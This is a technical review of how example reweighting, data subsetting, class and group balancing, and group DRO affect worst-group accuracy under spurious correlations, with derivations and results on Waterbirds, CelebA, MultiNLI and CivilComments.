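Weights matter when a model can't fit every training example. If a small model can't fit both the landbirds on land and the waterbirds on land, it will make its errors where they add least to the weighted loss. A network that interpolates fits every example, so the weights have little effect. If it gives every training image a 99.99% probability of the correct label, each loss is about 0.0001, and even a weight of 86 raises that only to 0.0086, which leaves very little to correct in any group.

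Many different settings of a large network fit the training data perfectly, so one might still hope that the weights influence which of them training finds. For linear models, they don't. Take the squared loss, with weight $q_i$ on example $i$ and learning rate $\eta$. Each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, x_i \left(\theta^{(t)\top} x_i - y_i\right)$$

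Every training step adds a multiple of each example $x_i$ to the parameters, and the example weights change only those multiples. If the examples are linearly independent, exactly one parameter setting reachable by such steps fits all the labels. Training that drives the loss to zero therefore ends at that setting, whatever positive weights it uses.

The logistic loss used for classification never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. Write them as a direction of length 1 multiplied by a size $R$, and let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, i.e. how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. When $R$ is large, the weighted loss of the example is approximately

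$$w_i\, e^{-R m_i} = e^{-(R m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

A weight of 86 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 86 \approx 4.45$ from $R m_i$. That is a large change when $R m_i$ is 5 and a small one when it is 50. As $R$ grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss whatever their weights, and the direction approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves as much room as possible around the boundary:

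$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}\; \min_i\; y_i\, \theta^{\top} x_i$$

The labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, and no weights appear in this formula. Removing examples can still change the boundary, because it depends on the examples closest to it, and subsetting may discard some of those.

Training approaches this limit very slowly. The gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-R}$, so $R$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen features and found that they had not reached the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. So we should expect the effect of the weights to fade, but not necessarily to vanish by the end of an ordinary training run.

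### Evidence from trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether non-linear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images, using 17 class weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the class weights had no clear relation to that number.

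The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because it uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some random variation. Even so, there is little sign that the weights had a lasting influence.

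Several variations help to identify the cause:

- A penalty on large weights in the network (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect. This fits the explanation above, since the penalty stops $R$ from growing.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit $R$, and it restored nothing.
- A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still showed an effect after 1,000 passes. The effect disappeared without the normalisation, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain.
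- Discarding examples of one class did change the predictions, and weights that should have compensated for the missing examples failed to do so.

A smaller rerun, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of the weights faded. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect when the classes were balanced but not when they were imbalanced, so it is a less dependable remedy than the original experiments suggested.

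The most relevant test for fine-tuning used BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. People usually fine-tune BERT on this task for three or four passes over the training data, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Reweighting can therefore still affect predictions when fine-tuning normally stops.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why reweighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but only began to tell the rare digits apart at about step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all four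 by step 70.

In this simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the matrix of training labels. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, the distinctions among the common classes are about $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong. Weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, are therefore enough to equalise the learning speeds, but training still ends at the same point. In Waterbirds, these weights would make a waterbird on land count 8 times as much as a landbird on land, compared with 62 times under weights proportional to $1/n_g$.

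### How general the result is

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave Byrd and Lipton's observation a formal basis for fixed weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended it to "generalised reweighting", which covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including methods such as group DRO that change the weights during training.

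Their results depend on the kind of model and loss:

| Model and loss | Result after long training |
|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Reweighted and standard training reach the same parameters |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Their outputs differ by an amount that shrinks to zero as the width grows |
| Linear, logistic loss | Both approach the maximum-margin classifier |
| Very wide network, logistic loss, weak L2 penalty | The network agrees with a maximum-margin classifier on test points that are not too close to its boundary |

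The proofs require linearly independent examples (or gradients, for networks), a small learning rate, and example weights that converge to positive values. They don't cover subsetting, because dropping an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

L2 regularisation prevents reweighting from producing the same model as standard training only if it is strong enough to harm the fit to the training data. For a wide network with the squared loss, if the regularised model still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised standard training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of 784 parameters trained on six digit images, five zeros and a one. Standard training, upweighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters, both with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty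 of 10, the parameters differed, and the training loss no longer reached zero.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an ordinary fine-tuned network, because the theory assumes very wide networks whose features barely change during training, and it does not include early stopping. But in the theory, the training examples and the starting parameters determine the end point of training. This makes pretraining and the choice of data more promising places to intervene than the weights on the examples.

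Zhai and colleagues point to another option, which is to use a loss that falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. The weighted loss of an example is then $w_i (R m_i)^{-\alpha} = R^{-\alpha}\, w_i\, m_i^{-\alpha}$. The size $R$ is a common factor for all examples, so the weights keep their influence however large $R$ becomes. In the limit of large $R$, adding a constant to the scores of a rare group, as Project-Probe-Aggregate does, has the same weakness as upweighting, but multiplying the scores by a constant does change the end point of training.

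### When larger models do worse on minority groups

If the effect of weights fades when a model can fit all its training data, a larger model may do worse on minority groups than a smaller one. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this on two datasets, with upweighting in both cases. On CelebA, they trained a small residual network from scratch and varied its width. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on the test set. Versions wide enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to random combinations of features from a frozen network. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most 57.6% once there were enough to fit all the training data. Average accuracy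 improved with size on both datasets.

Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. A model that relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorise the 240 images with the wrong background, 5% of the training set. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird's features are too unclear. If all images are about equally hard to memorise, relying on the background takes less memorisation once more than 5% of the birds are unclear. Upweighting does not change how many images either model has to memorise. Subsetting leaves 224 images, 112 of them with the wrong background, so relying on the bird takes less memorisation unless at least half of the birds are unclear.

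Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. Larger models did worse on the minority groups only when the majority groups were much bigger and the shortcut was also a less noisy signal than the task feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

Subsetting also reversed the trend on the real datasets. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, 10.5 points above the best upweighted network trained on all of it, with about the same average accuracy (88.9% and 88.7%). *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason why subsetting helps when data has heavy tails (frequent extreme values). The maximum-margin boundary depends on extreme examples, and a larger group contains more of them, so the boundary shifts in that group's favour. Making the groups equal in size removes this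 advantage.

### How far simple balancing goes

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared upsampling (which they call "reweighting") and subsetting with JTT and group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran every combination five times, and chose settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column shows how much the average fell when they considered only runs with weak regularisation and no early stopping.

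| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | −9.4 |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | −9.9 |
| Upsampling, by class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | −6.5 |
| Subsetting, by class | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | −8.5 |
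| Upsampling, by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | −12.0 |
| Subsetting, by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | −10.3 |

Class-balanced upsampling did at least as well on average as Just Train Twice (JTT), with one training run instead of two. Group-balanced subsetting came within 1.7 points of group DRO and took 5 minutes per pass instead of 39. Group DRO's entire lead came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group-balanced subsetting averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO.

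MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is weak. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing does more harm than good here. Hill and colleagues similarly report that the best mixture of groups for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

The results in the last column match what the interpolation argument predicts. Without regularisation and early stopping, upsampling by group lost 12 points, whereas subsetting by group lost 1.5. The best upsampling run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. By then, training had used each waterbird on land about 64 times but only roughly 64% of the landbirds on land at least once, so early stopping also discards some of the majority data.

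The scores in the table are high in large part because of careful tuning. Standard training reached 79.7% on CelebA in these experiments, compared with 41.1% in the 2019 experiments on group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. The comparison therefore applies when group labels are available at least for validation.

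### Balancing only the classes

Balancing the classes doesn't require group labels for the training data. LaBonte and colleagues studied the effect of class balancing without tuning the stopping point. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, training until the loss was close to zero.

With both upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training and ended no better than without balancing. These two datasets have the greatest class imbalance, 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the rare group within the rare class. In CelebA, class-balanced upsampling uses each image of a blond man 3.4 times per pass, or 67 times over a normal run of 20 passes, while the average non-blond image appears 12 times. The network can memorize the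 1,387 images of blond men and still use gender to predict hair color for everyone else.

Group labels do not prevent this collapse. Hill and colleagues balanced groups instead of classes and saw it on both datasets with upsampling and upweighting. Upweighting by group also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds.

Class-balanced subsetting avoided the collapse but did harm on Waterbirds. There are 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so balancing the classes removes 70% of the landbirds at random:

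| Group | Before | After class-balanced subsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

On Waterbirds, class-balanced subsetting leaves the background as predictive as before and removes 70% of the examples in one of the two minority groups. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It was the best of the techniques on that dataset. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class-balanced subsetting, but these results suggest that its value depends on which classes the small groups belong to. When group labels are available, subsetting by group avoids the problem, and Hill and colleagues confirmed that it works well on Waterbirds.

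### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, a compromise between subsetting and upsampling. It first discards part of the larger class, down to a chosen ratio, and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the difference. With a ratio of 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, about 2,226 landbirds remain. Of these, 111 are on water, twice as many as full subsetting would keep. Training then uses each waterbird 1.5 times per pass over the reduced set, compared with 2.2 times with upsampling alone.

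This gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1% worst-group accuracy at 2 to 1) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3 to 1). On CelebA it greatly reduced the collapse, but subsetting was still better, at 74.1%. The gain over upsampling on Waterbirds (79.9%) is small, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Upsampling to a partial balance without discarding any data gave worse results, so discarding data did contribute something.

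The ratio must also be chosen, but this may not require group labels. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same technique and ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy.

### Model size and the spread of features

LaBonte and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about model size from Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 study. They fine-tuned pretrained image models of six sizes and text models of five sizes, ranging from about 3 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fit all the training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well past the size at which models fit all the training data, while on CivilComments it dipped slightly after that point. Without balancing,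 or with the wrong technique, larger models had similar or lower worst-group accuracy, with the most severe declines on CivilComments.

The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues widened a network trained from scratch and added random combinations of fixed features, so the larger size mostly increased the capacity to memorise. A larger pretrained model also starts with better features, which make the bird easier to use for classification. The later experiments cannot separate the effect of better features from that of added capacity, so they support choosing a larger pretrained model but do not show that added capacity alone helps.

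Even with balanced classes, the groups differed inside the network. LaBonte and colleagues took the features just before the final layer, computed a covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$ for each group, and compared its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, which is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. For each class $y$ they then formed the ratio

$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group in } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group in } y)}$$

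This ratio was at least 1 for every class in all four datasets, except in one run on CelebA. This pattern, called spectral imbalance, suggests that the network represents minority examples less consistently, so more of them may fall on the wrong side of a decision boundary. The class with the higher ratio usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups, and it did in every run on CelebA and CivilComments.

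The comparison works only within a class. A majority group in one class can have a larger eigenvalue than a minority group in another, and the group with the largest eigenvalue overall did not always have the lowest accuracy. Sample size may also explain part of the pattern on Waterbirds, because estimates of the largest eigenvalue from as few as 56 examples tend to be too high. The results do not establish that the spread causes the errors.

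### Choosing a technique

The choice depends mainly on which labels exist and where the small groups are:

| Situation | Technique to try first |
|---|---|
| Group labels, and a shortcut that covers most of the data | Subsetting by group |
| Group labels, but a smallest group too small to teach the task | Upsampling by group, with early stopping |
| Class labels only, and the small groups are all in the smaller class | Subsetting by class |
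| Class labels only, and the larger class also contains a small group | Mixture balancing, or upsampling by class with early stopping |
| A weak shortcut, as in MultiNLI | Partial balancing, or group DRO |

Subsetting by group is the first choice because it takes little compute and still works with long training. On Waterbirds, 224 images were enough for a pretrained network. If only class labels exist, labelling the shortcut by hand in a few hundred examples will show whether the larger class contains a small group. Class balancing does nothing if the classes are already balanced. Upweighting is not the first choice in any of these cases because it has the same expected objective as upsampling and was less stable in Hill and colleagues' tests.

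Models trained with upsampling or upweighting should be monitored for overfitting to the minority group. The clearest sign is that training accuracy on the group approaches 100% while validation accuracy on it falls. Average accuracy will probably not reveal this. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, it was somewhat lower for subsetting but nearly the same for all the other balancing techniques, even where worst-group accuracy collapsed. Validation accuracy is also noisy when the group is small. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a drop of that size between two checkpoints may be chance.

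It also helps to calculate how many times training will repeat each minority example, which is the number of passes multiplied by $n/(G\,n_g)$. With upsampling by group, 100 passes repeat each image of a waterbird on land about 2,140 times. Another useful check is to train a second model without the weights and compare the two models' predictions on minority examples. If the models make nearly the same mistakes, the weights no longer have an effect. The remedy is then to stop training earlier, regularise more strongly or discard majority data, because larger weights will lose their effect in the same way.

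## Training for the worst group: group DRO

Group DRO adjusts the importance of each group during training so that the groups with the highest loss count most, whereas upweighting and upsampling set it before training starts. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues developed the version now in common use and found that it helps large networks little unless regularisation is much stronger than usual.

### The objective

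Distributionally robust optimisation means training for the worst case in a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet at test time:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

If the set of distributions that DRO prepares a model for is very broad, it includes some that would never occur in practice, and preparing for those makes the model worse on realistic data. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of known groups. For Waterbirds, these mixtures are all the distributions that differ from the training data only in how common each of the four groups is.

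Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ the group's share of the mixture. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such shares for $m$ groups is called the simplex, $\Delta_m$. The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.6, 1.8 and 0.2, an equal mixture has an average loss of 0.675. Moving any share from another group to the third raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 1.8 when the mixture contains only the third group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) states that the sum is linear in the shares, so its maximum lies at a corner of the simplex, where the mixture contains a single group.

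A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low average loss for any mixture of the groups. If no group has an expected loss above 0.4, changing the proportions can't push the average above 0.4. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses group DRO for this reason in a medical setting, where the groups are patients who had different combinations of tests. The size of each group depends on which tests doctors ordered, and their ordering habits may change.

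Although the worst mixture for a given model is a single group, the model with the lowest worst-group loss usually has several groups tied for the highest loss. If one group were clearly the worst, training could normally reduce its loss a little further at the expense of the others. Reducing the loss of a group below the maximum does not improve the objective.

### The algorithm

The obvious procedure is to find the worst group, take a gradient step on it and repeat. An earlier algorithm did roughly this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead keeps a weight for each group and shifts the weights gradually:

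1. Give each of the $m$ groups the weight $q_g = 1/m$.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model with a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, and return to step 2.

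In practice, each update uses the average loss of each group within a batch of examples. The table shows the calculation for one batch, with the losses from above and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.1.

| Group | Weight before | Loss | $\exp(0.1 \times \text{loss})$ | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.253 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.062 | 0.265 | 0.248 |
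| 3 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.197 | 0.299 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.255 | 0.238 |

Dividing the products by their sum, 1.072, gives the last column. The gradient step then reduces $0.235 L_1 + 0.248 L_2 + 0.279 L_3 + 0.238 L_4$.

One update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same, the third group would have 59% of the weight after 10 updates and 99.7% after 50. In a real run, the model improves on that group, so its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. After $t$ updates, the weights are

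$$q_g^{(t)} \propto \exp\Big(\eta_q \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g^{(s)}\Big)$$

where $L_g^{(s)}$ is the group's loss in batch $s$. The weights thus depend on the total loss so far, and a group that was hard early in training keeps a high weight until the others have accumulated as much loss.

If the step size for the group weights is zero, those weights stay fixed and the algorithm is the same as upsampling by group. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes over the data, because most of the time is spent computing gradients.

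*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) analyses the procedure as a repeated game in which one player chooses the model's parameters to lower the loss and the other chooses the group weights to raise it. Its algorithm draws each group with probability $q_g$, so a hard group supplies more examples rather than larger gradients.

### When the algorithm converges

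Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value, if one uses the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most

$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(a^2 b^2 + c^2 \ln m)}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

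The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A linear classifier on frozen features meets this condition, provided its weights and inputs are bounded. A fine-tuned neural network does not, so the evidence that the algorithm works for networks comes from experiments.

Because of the factor $m$ in the numerator, the number of examples needed for a given error grows at least with the square of the number of groups. Going from 4 groups to 64 therefore requires at least 256 times as many examples. The algorithms in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) need a number of examples proportional to $m \ln m$, which grows 48-fold over the same range. According to *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*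 (2024), no algorithm can do much better in general. These results also assume convexity, but they suggest caution about dividing the data into dozens of groups.

### Why regularisation decides the outcome

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the group DRO objective is already close to its minimum. The group weights also barely change, because with losses of about 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies them by about 1.00001.

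Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training and group DRO under three conditions, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA images and BERT on MultiNLI text. In the first, they used the usual settings and trained until the networks fitted nearly all the data, which took 300 passes for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. In the second, they raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. In the third, they kept the usual penalty but stopped early, after one pass for each image dataset and three for MultiNLI.

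| Condition | Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
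| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On CelebA, group DRO did no better than standard training with the usual settings. With early stopping, it classified 88.3% of the worst group correctly, compared with 25.0% for standard training.

Under the strong penalty, neither method could fit every training example, and each misclassified different ones. On the Waterbirds training set, standard training misclassified most of the waterbirds on land, while group DRO still classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly. A network with the same restrictions could therefore classify the minority groups well, but minimizing the average loss put little weight on those groups. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so group DRO's improvement carried over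 to new images.

Regularisation made standard training worse on the image datasets, which exaggerates some of these gaps. For example, the 79-point gap on Waterbirds with early stopping is between group DRO and a standard model that does much worse than an unregularised one. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO beat standard training by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

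Waterbirds is an exception, since group DRO gained 16.9 points there even with the usual settings. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly under those settings, which is true of the other two datasets. Sampling error on the smallest test groups is only about 2 points, so chance in the test set can't explain the difference. The group weights may have influenced the network early in training, before it fitted all the data, and the remaining passes may not have fully erased the effect. As with upweighting, converging to the same end point can take far longer than an ordinary run.

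The kind of regularisation matters too. For BERT on MultiNLI, adding a penalty left worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it at all seven strengths tried between 0.01 and 10, and only early stopping improved it.

### Adjusting for the size of each group

Even with strong regularisation, the gap between training and test performance is larger for small groups than for large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. A model with equal training loss in every group would therefore still do worse on new images from the smallest group.

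Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $L_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it, and $C$ is a constant that the user chooses. The square root follows the usual form of statistical bounds, in which the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which leads to these adjustments:

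| Group | Training images | $2/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |

The adjusted losses are equal when the training loss for waterbirds on land is 0.233 lower than for landbirds on land. If the network typically gives landbirds on land a 74% probability of the correct label (a loss of 0.30), it must give waterbirds on land about 94% (a loss of 0.067).

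The adjustment does not depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero and it affects training only through the group weights. In standard training it would add a constant to the loss, which would not change the trained model.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting that group's errors by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, so the average error rate almost doubled. Landbirds on land make up most of the average, and they get less weight when the smallest group gets more. Setting $C = 4$ overcorrected, improving results for the small groups but worsening them for the large ones.

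On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points, to 87.8%, and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. CelebA's smallest group is much larger, and the strong penalty had already made the gaps more similar, so there was less to correct. Sagawa and colleagues did not try the adjustment on MultiNLI.

Choosing $C$ requires group labels in the validation set and enough examples of the small groups. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually favourable because it splits each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds. A random tenth of the training data would contain only five or six waterbirds on land, too few to compare values of $C$.

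### Group DRO and upweighting

Because group DRO is a form of reweighting, fixed weights might work just as well. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upsampling by group, which they call upweighting. They gave all three methods in the table the same choice of penalties and the option to stop training at the best point on validation data, but only group DRO could also use the group adjustment.

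| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the image datasets, most of the improvement over standard training came from balancing the groups. Group DRO scored another 3.4 and 5.6 points higher, but each worst-group figure has a sampling error of 1 to 3 points, and the group adjustment may account for part of the difference. Group DRO's lead is clear only on MultiNLI, where it is 12.9 points. These results are consistent with the later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

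On MultiNLI, upweighting appeared to overemphasise the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling uses each example in the smallest of the six groups about 23 times per pass, even after the network has learned them. Group DRO lowers the group's weight once its loss falls below the others', and a group that is rare but easy never gets a high weight.

#### When fixed weights can give the same result

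If the loss is convex, there is always some fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two groups:

$$L_1 = \theta^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$$

The higher of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both are 0.44. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 do give $\theta = 2/3$, but someone who started from equal weights, or from weights based on group size, could not know to use them without first solving the group DRO problem.

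If the loss is not convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two equally common data points. One model has a loss of 0.6 on both. Two other models each do well on one point but have a loss of 1.0 on the other, so the first model has the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose the other two each have zero loss on their better point. Whatever the weights, at least one point has a weight of 0.5 or less, and the model that fails only on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. The first model's weighted loss is always 0.6, so minimising a weighted average never selects it.

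This counterexample shows that the group DRO objective can define a better target than any fixed weighting, but the online algorithm is not guaranteed to reach that target in a neural network.

### Missing and imprecise groups

Group DRO still worked fairly well with imprecise groups in one test on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that were not shortcuts (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Together with hair colour, these define 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used gender itself and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

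A missing group is a more serious problem because the objective leaves it out entirely. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that every division of the population contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either standard training already solves the remaining group DRO problem, or some solution to that problem does worse than standard training on the omitted group. The paper does not establish how often this harm occurs or how large it is. The objective also leaves out shifts within a known group, though *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends it to cover some of them.

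### Do the gains persist in newer models?

Group DRO still outperforms standard training in some settings, but usually by less than in 2019, partly because standard training has improved. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, careful tuning reduced group DRO's lead to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA, while it remained at 10.4 on MultiNLI.

Many recent tables can't settle the question because they repeat old results, so a high score for group DRO in a 2026 paper may come from a ResNet-50 trained in 2019. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from the 2019 paper and does not retrain the method on any dataset. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the baselines in their main table as reported figures rather than a controlled comparison.

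Among the studies that trained with group DRO again, it worked best when the groups combined the label with the shortcut. With these groups, it did well in Alloula and colleagues' tests and on features from Zhu and colleagues' large CLIP model. Delzer and Bender applied it to models that had already learned a shortcut, using very little data to correct them. It gave steady but moderate improvements and sometimes needed hundreds of passes through the data. Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose the best checkpoint because the validation set had so few minority examples.

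Results with other kinds of groups are weaker. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared group DRO with standard training on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately on each dataset. Group DRO scored higher than standard training on the worse-off group in two datasets, by 1.7 points for skin-disease images and 0.3 for Waterbirds, and lower in the other five, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

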